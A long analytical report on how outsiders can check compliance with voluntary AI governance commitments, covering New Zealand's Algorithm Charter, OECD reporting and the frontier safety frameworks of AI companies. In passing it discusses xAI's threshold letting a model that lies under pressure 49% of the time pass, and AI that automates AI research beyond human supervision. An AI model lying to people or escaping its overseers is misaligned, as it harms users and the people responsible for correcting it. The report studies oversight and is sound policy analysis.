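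Some agencies worried that the matrix was too easy to "game", since each agency rates its own work. Agencies that had read one another's case studies also thought that one of the others had underestimated the risk of a key algorithm. The review names neither the agency nor the algorithm, so nobody outside government can judge who was right. The disagreement may have been an honest one, like that between the fines office and the student-loan office. It is still the review's best evidence that self-ratings diverge, because the officials who objected knew the matrix and had seen the details. They could object only because they had exchanged case studies, which most agencies had not done.

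More fundamentally, many agencies were unclear about what would count as complying with the commitments. Outside assessors face the same problem. For example, the Charter requires agencies to identify and manage bias, but an algorithm can do well on one measure of bias and badly on another. If an agency picks one measure in good faith and a critic prefers another, neither can show whether the agency has complied.

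### The agency that stayed out

One agency that was a sophisticated user of algorithms had not signed, mainly because it feared that it couldn't find the resources to comply. Taylor Fry considered the agency better placed than most to judge the effort required, though the agency seemed to have misread parts of the Charter and so may have overestimated that effort. The agency said that it was considering signing in the near future. The review did not name it, but of the 14 agencies it lists as interviewed, only the Customs Service is missing from the list of signatories that Stats NZ gave its minister in July 2022. Customs was still absent from the Charter's official page in mid-2026.

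Signatories, by contrast, mostly reported little burden, which the reviewers attributed partly to how few had begun to apply the commitments to particular algorithms. A vague pledge can therefore select the wrong agencies, because those that read it strictly expect a heavy burden and stay away, while those that read it loosely sign and take on almost none.

Some signatories had nothing to apply the Charter to. Before the Public Service Commission signed in 2021, it looked for places where algorithms might be useful to it and found none. The Commission explained in its *Information request regarding Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024) that it had signed to support a consistent approach across the public service. That is a reasonable motive, but using the list of signatories to measure care would rank the Commission, which has no algorithms, above a non-signatory that had thought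 hard about what the commitments would demand.

### From recommendations to a toolkit

Stats NZ did not publish the review for more than seven months. In a briefing to the minister on 27 July 2022, shortly before publication, officials supported the findings and said they were working out a "phased approach" to the remaining recommendations. When a member of the public then asked for the action plan, Stats NZ refused that part of the request, saying that the document did not exist or could not be found (*Official Information Act request*, 2022). The broadcaster RNZ reported the absence of a plan that month (*Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'*, 2022).

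The government then made a public commitment under the Open Government Partnership, an international agreement to increase transparency. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*, Stats NZ was to set up a network for signatories by June 2023, design an implementation plan for the most important recommendations by the end of 2023, and provide tools and guidance by the end of 2024. The Partnership's reviewers rated the commitment's ambition as low and its early results as moderate.

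Taylor Fry scored each recommendation from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease, with 5 as the most important or the easiest. The table shows some of those scores alongside what followed. The entries on the register and the oversight body rely on a review of government AI policy by the practitioner johnielb, which tracked progress on the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Importance | Ease | What followed |
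|---|---|---|---|
| A network in which signatories share experience | 5 | 4 | First met in June 2023, then about once a quarter |
| Clearer guidance on what the Charter covers | 4 | 3 | A screening questionnaire, December 2023 |
| A more detailed tool for assessing risk | 3 | 3 | An impact assessment toolkit, December 2023 |
| A public register of algorithms, updated yearly | 4 | 2 | A promise of a central AI register by 2027 |
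| A body to oversee the Charter | 4 | 1 | An expert panel on AI without oversight powers |
| Non-binding audits of compliance | 3 | 1 | Not among the milestones for 2023–24 |

The measures that help agencies came first and were easier. A register, audits and an oversight body would have helped outsiders, and Taylor Fry scored all three as hard. The experts who suggested audits had in mind a local model, Archives New Zealand's checks of agencies' record-keeping on a five-year cycle. The score for ease covers both the effort required and how clear the solution is, so a low score is a reason for delay. But agencies that have rated their algorithms already have most of what would go into a register. The network soon ran into the problem that the non-signatory had foreseen. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa*, a post about the network's December 2023 meeting, describes the cost of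 carrying out and governing AI projects as a prominent worry among members.

The toolkit is the most substantial result of the review. According to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023), a short screening questionnaire, the Algorithm Threshold Assessment, replaces the Charter's risk matrix. Staff consider whether the algorithm is likely to automate, inform or replace decisions with a "material impact", meaning a real and potentially harmful effect on people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. They also consider whether it uses sensitive personal information or any form of AI likely to have such an impact. If they answer "yes" or "unsure" to any question, they should complete a much longer questionnaire and write a report on the risks and how to control them.

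This improves on the matrix because doubt now leads to more scrutiny, whereas an official who was unsure about a cell in the matrix could choose the lower one. The guide also advises staff to discuss the question with colleagues who know about privacy, law and risk, and it gives useful examples. Software that turns handwriting into text for an archive is unlikely to have a material impact, but the same software reading application forms for a public service might, because it could misread some people's handwriting and cause their applications to fail.

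The fines office and the student-loan office would now probably agree more often, since both algorithms lead to decisions about people's income. But the guide excludes impacts that are minor or highly unlikely, so the fines office could repeat its calculation of 1 in 2,000 and still tick "no". The toolkit is also voluntary, like the Charter, and agencies may adopt all of it or only the parts that suit them.

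The toolkit did not fully replace the matrix. In mid-2026 the official page still showed the matrix as the way to decide when the Charter applies, and still described Stats NZ as "now commencing" work on the review's findings. An agency following the page and one following the toolkit could therefore reach different answers, both based on official advice.

### What Canada fixes in advance

Taylor Fry named Canada's impact assessment tool as a possible template. Canada's directive on automated decisions has many of the same requirements as the Charter but sets more of the details centrally. According to johnielb, both require agencies to explain decisions, but only the directive describes what a sufficient explanation contains. Both also require human oversight, but the directive allows lower-impact algorithms to operate without a person directly involved. Canadian federal agencies must publish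 their impact assessments on a government website.

Under these rules, an outsider can find the algorithm's impact level in the published assessment, look up what the directive requires at that level, such as a particular kind of peer review, and then look for evidence that the agency did it. In New Zealand, even when an agency publishes a high risk rating, the public learns only that the agency must apply six commitments, and the agency itself decides what those commitments require. A Canadian agency could still understate its algorithm's impact, but it would have to do so in a public document that others could challenge.

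Canada has also kept its rules more current, reviewing the directive four times, twice since the release of ChatGPT. The Charter is broader in other respects. It calls on agencies to engage with the communities that an algorithm affects, which in Canada depends on the result of an assessment, and to embed an indigenous perspective, which the directive doesn't require. New Zealand's agencies found these commitments the hardest to put into practice, so the Charter's broader scope has made compliance somewhat harder to check.

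### Searching websites and writing letters

Without a register, outsiders who want to know what signatories have done can search their websites or ask them. In December 2025 johnielb searched each signatory's site for the word "algorithm" and found only one agency-wide stocktake reported by the agency itself, the Ministry of Justice's list. He also found that no agency had published a completed impact assessment in the toolkit's first two years.

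This is one person's review, by someone who was arguing for a public register, and a search for one word can miss things. Taylor Fry had found several lists online in 2021. The police had also published their stocktake, though they had commissioned it from consultants, so it may not count as self-reported. The same review reports no public news of the signatories' network since September 2023, but there was a post about its December meeting. The true number of stocktakes may therefore be somewhat higher than one, but it would have to be much higher to show that signatories in general had done what the transparency commitment suggests.

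Letters from the agencies support the same conclusion. New Zealand's Official Information Act 1982 lets people ask government bodies for the information they hold, normally with a reply within 20 working days. On 3 April 2024, a master's student at the University of Auckland used it to send signatories the same seven questions, based on the Charter's commitments. The student asked for any documents on how the agency met each commitment, and for its contact point for public inquiries. The requests served as a small survey of what implementing documents existed, which agencies were legally required to answer.

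Several agencies held no relevant documents. One was the Ministry for the Environment (2024), which had signed the charter almost four years earlier but had not yet catalogued its algorithms. It planned to start that month and to publish a contact address once it had decided which part of the ministry would do the work. It saw little risk, because none of the algorithms it had identified focused on individuals. But it also looked after several models that local councils use for zoning decisions, which can greatly affect people who own or rent property in the area.

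Other replies depended on what the agency thought the Charter covered. Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, also held nothing. It explained in its *Official Information Act request* (2024) that it works with data from Stats NZ, which is subject to Stats NZ's own Charter standards, and so it does not use the risk matrix in its publications. This treats the Charter as a rule about data, although the commitments also concern what an agency does with its analysis. Te Hiringa Mahara, the Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission, said in its *Official information request for information* (2024) that it used no algorithms that inform or make decisions. But it had written algorithms to analyse mental health data for its public reports, and it was preparing to publish an explanation of them. It also named a director as its contact, making it one of the few agencies that clearly met that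 part of the Charter in its reply.

The Ministry of Transport (2024) said it used algorithms only in a transport model still under development and had limited formal documentation. The New Zealand Defence Force (2024) had adopted an approach in 2023 that it described as aligned with the new toolkit, and was in the early stages.

The student could not have learned much of this from the agencies' websites. When an agency has published no implementing document, an outsider without a right to ask can't tell whether it has no algorithms, has not looked, or has looked and kept the results private. The student could tell these cases apart from the letters, at least where the agency answered candidly. The Public Service Commission has no algorithms, and the Ministry for the Environment had not finished looking.

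Requests are less useful beyond that point. An agency searches its own files using its own definition of an algorithm, so a reply that shows no problems may only reflect a narrow reading of the Charter. The Act covers only information that an agency already holds, so an agency that has skipped a review doesn't have to carry it out and can simply reply that it holds no documents. Replies go to the person who asked, and several agencies publish only those that they think are of wide public interest.

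In May 2022, Scott asked Stats NZ for the Charter's year-one review through FYI, a website that publishes information requests and the replies (*Year One Review of the Algorithm Charter*, 2022). In August he asked for the action plan and for a "maturity assessment" that Stats NZ had begun to find gaps in its own compliance. Stats NZ replied with the draft framework, which has more than two dozen questions arranged under the Charter's commitments, with columns for what the agency has done, links to evidence, and gaps. One question is whether members of the public can find and use the contact point, which is a stricter test than whether one exists.

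The framework is close to the common standard that agencies had told Taylor Fry they lacked. It would let two signatories answer the same questions and point to evidence that others could check. But Stats NZ had tried it on only two internal cases before a COVID-19 lockdown in August 2021 interrupted the work. It declined to release the results, arguing that officials needed to express opinions freely while the documents were still drafts, but said it still intended to publish a report when the work was complete. Scott could have complained to the Ombudsman, who can investigate a refusal.

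## The OECD AI Principles: governments and companies report on themselves

New Zealand law required agencies to answer the student who wrote to them, but the OECD cannot require answers from the governments that adhere to its AI Principles or from the companies it has questioned since 2025. Each government or company decides whether to reply to the OECD's questions and how much to disclose.

A self-report is good evidence that a policy exists, because readers can usually look the policy up. Its admissions are also fairly credible, since few governments would invent their own failures. It is much weaker evidence of what happens in practice. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of the AI risks that 200 of the world's largest companies mention in public, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that disclosure can mislead in both directions. A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, perhaps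 to protect a competitive advantage, or disclose a risk that it does little to manage.

### Counting policies

The OECD tracks government policies mainly through a survey. Since 2020 it has had a contact person in each participating government, whom it invites twice a year to list new AI policies on a standard form, with fields such as budget and target group. The answers go into a public database on its website, OECD.AI. The OECD also publishes occasional reports on implementation. Its 2021 report covered only the five recommendations to governments, while its 2023 report also gave examples of policies for the five principles. The most consequential was the OECD (2024) report prepared for its council in April 2024, because the council relied on it when revising the Recommendation nine days later.

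The 2024 report includes most of the counts below. The earliest figure comes from a presentation by the OECD on its 2021 findings.

| Count | What the OECD counted | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 600 initiatives from over 60 countries (2021) | Strategies and policies in the database | How large each one was, and whether it was carried out |
| 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from 46 adherent countries and the EU (January 2024) | The same, three years on | The same |
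| 41 adherents with a national AI strategy, three more preparing one | Government-wide plans | What the plans changed |
| Over 300 initiatives on inclusive growth and well-being | Policies related to that principle | Whether growth became more inclusive |
| Over 200 initiatives on skills and jobs | Policies related to that recommendation | How many workers found better jobs |

The term "initiative" is very broad. The report's examples include a Dutch rule that public authorities must assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights, Austrian legislation on self-driving cars, a British programme to bring more women into data science, and Korean school textbooks on AI ethics. A total count of initiatives gives each the same weight. The total can also rise without any change in policy, because more governments report or a contact person becomes more diligent.

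The count of strategies has a similar weakness. A separate OECD country study, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, found that Ireland's AI strategy had no budget of its own. Public money for AI reached projects through various ministries, often within broader programmes. Ireland may well be spending enough, but its inclusion among the 41 doesn't show whether it is. According to the 2024 report, arrangements for checking how national strategies are working, such as Canada's AI observatory, are still rare.

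The OECD took the large number of initiatives as proof of the adherents' commitment, and for principle after principle it wrote that "evidence indicates progress". That is fair as a statement about effort, but the OECD relied only on the survey, the two earlier reports and a questionnaire to government delegates, so it had no direct evidence on whether any AI system in use met a principle. It was more critical on jobs, saying that governments needed to do more to monitor AI's effect on the labour market.

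In response to the questionnaire that the OECD sent out in December 2023, adherents reported that their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures. Some also lacked money or technical knowledge, and some asked the OECD for better monitoring, including benchmarks. One said that more work might be needed to find out whether the principles were effective, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems. These answers are more informative than the counts, but they come from a minority of adherents. The chart of the opportunities that adherents see in advanced AI has 17 respondents. The chart of risks has seven, although the text beside it describes what "most Adherents" regard as the main risks.

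### Four ways to be transparent

The transparency principle asks those who build or run AI systems to help people in four ways: to understand AI in general, to know when they are dealing with it, to understand a result that affects them, and to challenge a result that harms them. The 2024 report lists measures from many countries under this heading. Four of them have little in common:

| Country | Measure | Whom it binds or guides | What has to be open |
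|---|---|---|---|
| France | Digital Republic Law, 2016 | Government | The algorithms that government uses |
| United Kingdom | Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, 2022 | Public bodies, through guidelines | Information about the algorithmic tools they use |
| Norway | Public Administration Act | Public bodies | The reasons for a decision about a particular person |
| Japan | Digital Platform Transparency Act | Designated online platforms | Their dealings with business users |

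Suppose an agency refuses a woman housing benefit after a computer program flags her application. Norway's law entitles her to reasons she can use in an appeal, whether or not a program was involved. Under the French law and the British standard, she would more likely learn that there is a program and something about how it works, which may not explain her own refusal. The Japanese law would not help her, though it could help a shopkeeper whose products have dropped down a platform's search results.

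Each measure serves some part of the principle. The OECD does not rank them, and would struggle to without first deciding whether an explanation to one person is worth more than a public description of the tool. The table compares individual measures, not whole countries, because all four countries have other laws that affect transparency. To compare the countries, an outsider would have to collect those laws too, then find out whether agencies and platforms obey them.

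A list of measures tracks compliance only loosely. France passed its law three years before the principles existed, so the principles cannot have prompted it. Two Canadian items on the list, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, were parts of a single bill that had not become law. The OECD has better evidence of influence where governments say they used its text. Britain and Israel based their own cross-sector principles on it, and Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on it for their national strategies.

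### A questionnaire for companies

The OECD also collects reports from companies on how they apply a code of conduct produced by the G7, a group of large advanced economies. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in that city, and in December its ministers adopted a package that included the voluntary code for organisations developing advanced AI. The code recommends 11 actions, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. At the G7's request, the OECD then developed a way to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework in February 2025 and said companies could now provide "comparable information" about how they manage risk (OECD, 2025).

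The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The sections ran from how an organisation identifies risks and handles incidents to how it labels AI-generated content and what safety research it funds. Organisations answered in their own words, at any length, and chose whether to describe the whole company or particular models.

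According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a filer must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and should report every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full without reviewing or verifying them, and its register carries a notice that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The main safeguard is therefore that filers make their statements publicly and under their own names.

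By 30 November 2026 the register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce filed in both years, and so did Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. Japanese companies were the largest national group in 2025. Newcomers in 2026 included Cohere, several small French firms and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. Of the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, only six have filed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have not. Some of the remaining seven may be ineligible, because a filer must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a partner body, or that adheres to the Principles.

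A promise to file a report is one of the few in this field that anyone can check in a minute. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under a new version of the questionnaire. Six months later, fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the register. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one, while Anthropic had filed despite not being on the list. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the missing ones may just be late.

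Even the absentees may be more open than most large companies. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge a single AI risk, and they estimated that the share among the largest 1,000 was 62%. The filings therefore come from organisations unusually willing to discuss AI risk, and are a poor guide to the rest.

### What the filings revealed

In the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 filings. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to the report's summary, larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole. Use of tools that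 show where content came from, such as watermarks, remained limited beyond some large firms.

The finding about watermarks is probably more reliable, since a firm that used them would have good reason to mention them. The finding about large firms is harder to interpret. They have more staff both to write reports and to manage risks, so a reader cannot easily tell better reporting from better risk management. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) attributed part of the wide variation between filings to the unstructured reporting tool.

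Bogen and colleagues found such differences throughout the 24 filings they examined, which ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers, which use AI in their own products or operations. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and several marked a number of questions "not applicable".

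They still support the framework. Its open format let both a telecoms operator and a start-up with fewer than ten employees take part, whereas a rigid format might have included questions irrelevant to them. Writing the report may also push less experienced organisations to improve their risk management and larger ones to get their departments talking to each other. Companies would get these benefits even if outsiders could not compare their reports.

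Other defenders focus more on outsiders. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued that common reference points help good practices spread and make rules less fragmented. Amanda Craig of Microsoft thought the framework could streamline reporting as expectations settle. Both arguments are plausible, but these benefits could occur even if readers couldn't tell a careful company from a careless one.

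Saeri and colleagues call the OECD reporting framework voluntary, self-attested and unverified. For corporate reporting on AI in general, they recommend asking each company which risks it faces and which safeguard addresses which risk. Otherwise, a company can list safeguards without connecting any of them to a risk. Bogen and colleagues want stronger verification and a clearer idea of who the reports are for, and they doubt that public reporting alone can ensure thorough risk management. Participating organisations may resist stricter requirements. University of Tokyo researchers who had interviewed 11 of them met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

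The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries, and it addresses some of the variation. It is shorter and more structured, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and distinguishes model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The changes should make it easier to compare developers, although the OECD (2026) presented them mainly as a way to bring in small and medium-sized firms.

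### Common questions and common metrics

Respondents to the Hiroshima questionnaire all answer the same questions, but they do not share a metric that would put their answers on the same scale by fixing the unit, the method of measurement and the cases that count. The answers can therefore all address the questions and still be impossible to rank.

Suppose the OECD asks three companies how they test a model before release. Company A, from the earlier example, requires independent specialists to test each model for 30 days. Company C recruits 400 volunteers who try to misuse the model in 12 languages. Company D has a committee of its board approve every test plan. To say which approach is best, a reader must decide how much time, breadth and authority matter, and the questionnaire includes no guidance on that. Longer answers would not help much, because the reader would have more details to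 compare and still no guidance on how to weigh them.

Suppose that the OECD replaces the question with a metric, the share of models released in the past two years that outside specialists tested for at least 25 days. Company A allowed 30 days for four of its five models and 20 for the fifth, so it reports 80%. With a minimum of 20 days, it would have reported 100%. Company C reports zero, even if its volunteers find more faults than company A's specialists. The metric ranks companies, but whoever drafts it largely determines the ranking, and companies will soon learn to buy 25 days of cheap testing.

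A metric does not guarantee true answers, either. Company A could falsely report 100% whichever minimum applied, but that figure would be easier to disprove than a vague paragraph because one dated test record would contradict it.

Saeri and colleagues see a hopeful precedent in climate reporting. Companies at first disclosed their emissions in inconsistent formats, but an international task force issued common recommendations in 2017, and these later became part of mandatory standards. When Britain required listed companies to report emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. On this view, the Hiroshima filings are an early, untidy stage of something more useful. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because companies can all report greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody has an equivalent unit for the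 risk of an AI model.

The OECD has begun to build metrics for governments. In February 2026 it published the OECD.AI Index, which it presents as a way to track progress in implementing the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). The index combines 28 indicators to compare OECD member countries. OECD statisticians convert the indicators to a common scale, estimate missing values, and weight and add the results.

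The index covers only the five recommendations to governments, although OECD's *AI Index* describes an original plan to build on all ten principles and have the index ready for the 2024 review. The published version leaves out the five principles for AI systems and their makers, which include fairness, transparency and safety. This is probably because countries already keep statistics on things like research spending, but there is no agreed measure of how well a country's AI systems explain their decisions. A government could therefore score well even if its benefits agency gave refused applicants no explanation. The index does not score adherents outside the OECD, such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

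The OECD also surveyed governments about their own use of AI for its 2025 Digital Government Index and scored their answers, including those on transparency in the use of algorithms and on oversight bodies. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, most member countries improved or held steady between 2023 and 2025, and Estonia, France, Korea and the United Kingdom did consistently well. Germany and the United States have no scores because neither government took part in the survey.

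## The Seoul commitments: how company frameworks agree and diverge

Outsiders can check the simplest promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments without a metric. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, and anyone can look for it on the company's website. Comparing the frameworks' contents takes much more work, partly because companies keep rewriting them.

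### Who has published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the 16 original signatories about a week after the Paris summit. It found that ten had not publicly met every part of the Seoul commitments. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had published a draft, so the project's assessment reflects its own opinions of the documents' quality as well as whether they exist.

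METR had counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025, including xAI's draft, and its December 2025 update lists the same twelve companies. Four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, bringing the total to 20 signatories, eight of them without a framework.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
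| Other material on AI safety, but no framework of this kind | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

At least two of the companies without a framework still had not published one in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index found no framework from Mistral AI or Zhipu.ai (now called Z.ai), almost 16 months after the deadline. Z.ai has also signed a Chinese set of safety commitments and has published no framework for those either.

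Mistral argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Businesses that use such models can add the safety controls they need, and independent experts can examine the models. This is a reason for an open developer's framework to differ from a closed developer's, but a weaker reason to have no framework, since Meta's covers open releases and assumes that an attacker may retrain the model.

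### Where the frameworks agree

Under a typical framework, the company tests a new model to see whether it could, for example, help an amateur make a known pathogen. If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring accounts and training the model to refuse certain requests. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. If these measures are not enough, the company holds the model back.

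METR looked for nine elements of this scheme in the twelve frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some arrangement for accountability and a plan for updating the framework. Eleven cover weight security, and nine define capability thresholds. Only seven commit to full capability elicitation, METR's term for testing hard enough to bring out everything the model can do.

The frameworks also overlap on the risks they cover. Eleven include biological or chemical weapons, ten include cyberattacks, and six include AI that automates AI research, which could speed up progress beyond the company's ability to supervise it.

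Much of this agreement predates the Seoul commitments. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. In August 2024, METR compared three frameworks and described the pattern they shared. METR therefore has some stake in finding that later companies followed the pattern, but it quotes the relevant passages, so readers can judge.

METR credits both Microsoft and Nvidia with conditions for halting development, which shows how little a company has to write to qualify. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, "we will pause development and deployment". Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", a phrase that doesn't specify who would decide a pause is necessary or on what grounds.

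### Which risks count as severe

The Seoul text asks for a framework "focused on severe risks" but does not list them, and companies have chosen different ones. Cohere's framework differs most from the others. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR does not list biological weapons or loss of human control among Cohere's concerns. This probably reflects Cohere's customers, which are mostly businesses that worry more about a biased hiring tool than about a pathogen. But the Seoul promise concerned risks to the public, and a framework designed around customers' ordinary problems addresses only part of it.

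OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in April that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Five months later, Google DeepMind's revised framework included a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it labelled exploratory. Each company can defend its choice because outsiders have no basis in the Seoul commitments for calling either one a departure.

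Companies that worry about the same risk differ on how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In its August 2025 framework, xAI defined catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind gives no number. A cyberattack on a power grid that did $5 billion of damage and killed nobody would therefore meet xAI's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

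### Where the line falls

Companies that agree on a risk and its severity still have to decide when a model has become dangerous. Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons, but the wording of each threshold affects which models count as dangerous. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the "baseline of tools available in 2021". Amazon also asks about non-experts, but counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

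The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Suppose amateurs complete 10% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 45% with the tools publicly available today, and 50% with a new model. The model adds 40 percentage points over OpenAI's 2021 baseline and five over Amazon's baseline of publicly available tools. If those tools include rivals' chatbots, Amazon's baseline rises whenever the industry releases a better one. A series of small improvements could then take amateurs from 10% to 90% without any single model crossing Amazon's threshold.

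OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it could require expensive safeguards that would do little to improve safety when a model adds nothing to what a free rival already offers.

In August 2025 xAI instead measured refusals. It would release a model only if the model answered "less than 1 out of 20" restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model with expert knowledge of weapons would therefore pass if it declined often enough. The threshold is precise, but outsiders cannot repeat the test because xAI ran it on an internal set of questions.

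A second xAI threshold is easier to check because outside researchers with access to the model can run the test it relies on, MASK, which measures whether models lie under pressure. xAI required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2", so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Like company B's rule in the earlier example, this threshold is easy to meet because it demands so little. The Future of Life Institute also noted that xAI tied neither of its figures to a specific threat.

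Most companies describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the science is young. But two honest assessors can disagree over whether a model's help is "meaningful" or "significant". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the commitments vague enough that it is difficult to tell whether companies have kept them.

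### When a company would stop, and who decides

In the Seoul commitments, companies pledged to stop both developing and releasing a model if its risks stay above the thresholds. As of December 2025, by METR's count, only six of the 20 signatories had conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for holding back a release, Magic and Nvidia only for halting development, and Cohere had conditions for neither.

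The difference matters most for dangers that arise before release. A thief could steal an unreleased model's weights, or employees could already be using the model for research, and Amazon's promise not to deploy would not apply in either case.

Even the six are not equally firm, as the wording that METR compared shows:

| Company | What it would do | Where it keeps discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "pause development and deployment" | It judges whether it can "sufficiently mitigate" the risk |
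| OpenAI | "halt further development" at the highest threshold until it has specified suitable safeguards | Its leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks" |
| Google DeepMind | Continue if it deems the risk acceptable | It may "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate" |
| Amazon | "not deploy the model" until it has added safeguards | It decides which safeguards are "appropriate" |

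If each company built a model that crossed its threshold, failed to secure it and carried on, an employee at Microsoft could point to the promise to pause and to an internal assessment that the risk remained. An employee at Google DeepMind would have a harder time showing a breach, because the company's framework introduces the conditions for going ahead with the words "if, for example". The company could offer a justification that is not on the list and still be within its framework.

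The companies also differ in how clearly they name the decision-maker. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a person they designate can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve. Meta gives the decision to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk. Google DeepMind refers to the "appropriate governance function", and xAI's August 2025 text did not identify a decision-maker.

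Naming someone gives outsiders a person to question afterwards, though it does not make the decision independent, since all of these people work for the company. It also makes overrides visible in principle, because if OpenAI's leadership rejected its advisers' recommendation, the recommendation would be on file to compare with the decision.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' releases already pose if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. For models that could fully automate its research teams, it recommends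 a very high level of security but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company that withholds an equally capable model prevents little harm. It also loses customers and therefore some influence over how the industry behaves.

These clauses become a problem when several companies have them. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated eight out of ten, and one cuts its own to five to save money. A rival that is allowed to match its competitors can then drop to five, and a rival that must stay more protective can drop to six. If a fourth company enters the market at three, both can drop again. Nothing in the clauses would bring any company back up to eight. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that for all the developers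 "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". OpenAI's condition about overall risk would slow this decline, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

These clauses also make compliance harder to check. An outsider judging whether a company was entitled to relax a safeguard needs evidence about that company's model and about its rivals' models and safeguards, and most of that evidence is confidential. OpenAI's duty to announce a change helps because outsiders at least know when to ask for evidence.

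### How the texts have changed

xAI's framework shows how much a reader can miss by looking at a single version. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February 2025, applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI had therefore published a document around the Paris deadline that covered nothing it had built or was building. It described numerical thresholds that "could be used", and promised an updated version within three months.

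The update took six months. The version that xAI (2025) released on 20 August described thresholds that the company "may utilize" and included the two figures on restricted questions and dishonesty. At the end of December, xAI (2025) replaced it with a new framework that also includes quantitative thresholds and was written to comply with California's law on frontier AI. A further version from xAI (2026), dated 30 June, draws on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

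The Future of Life Institute assessed xAI on its August 2025 framework, although the December replacement had appeared five months before the assessment's cut-off date. Some of the Institute's criticisms, including that the framework lacks a decision-maker, may therefore be out of date. An assessor comparing nine companies has to track dozens of revisions and can easily use an old version.
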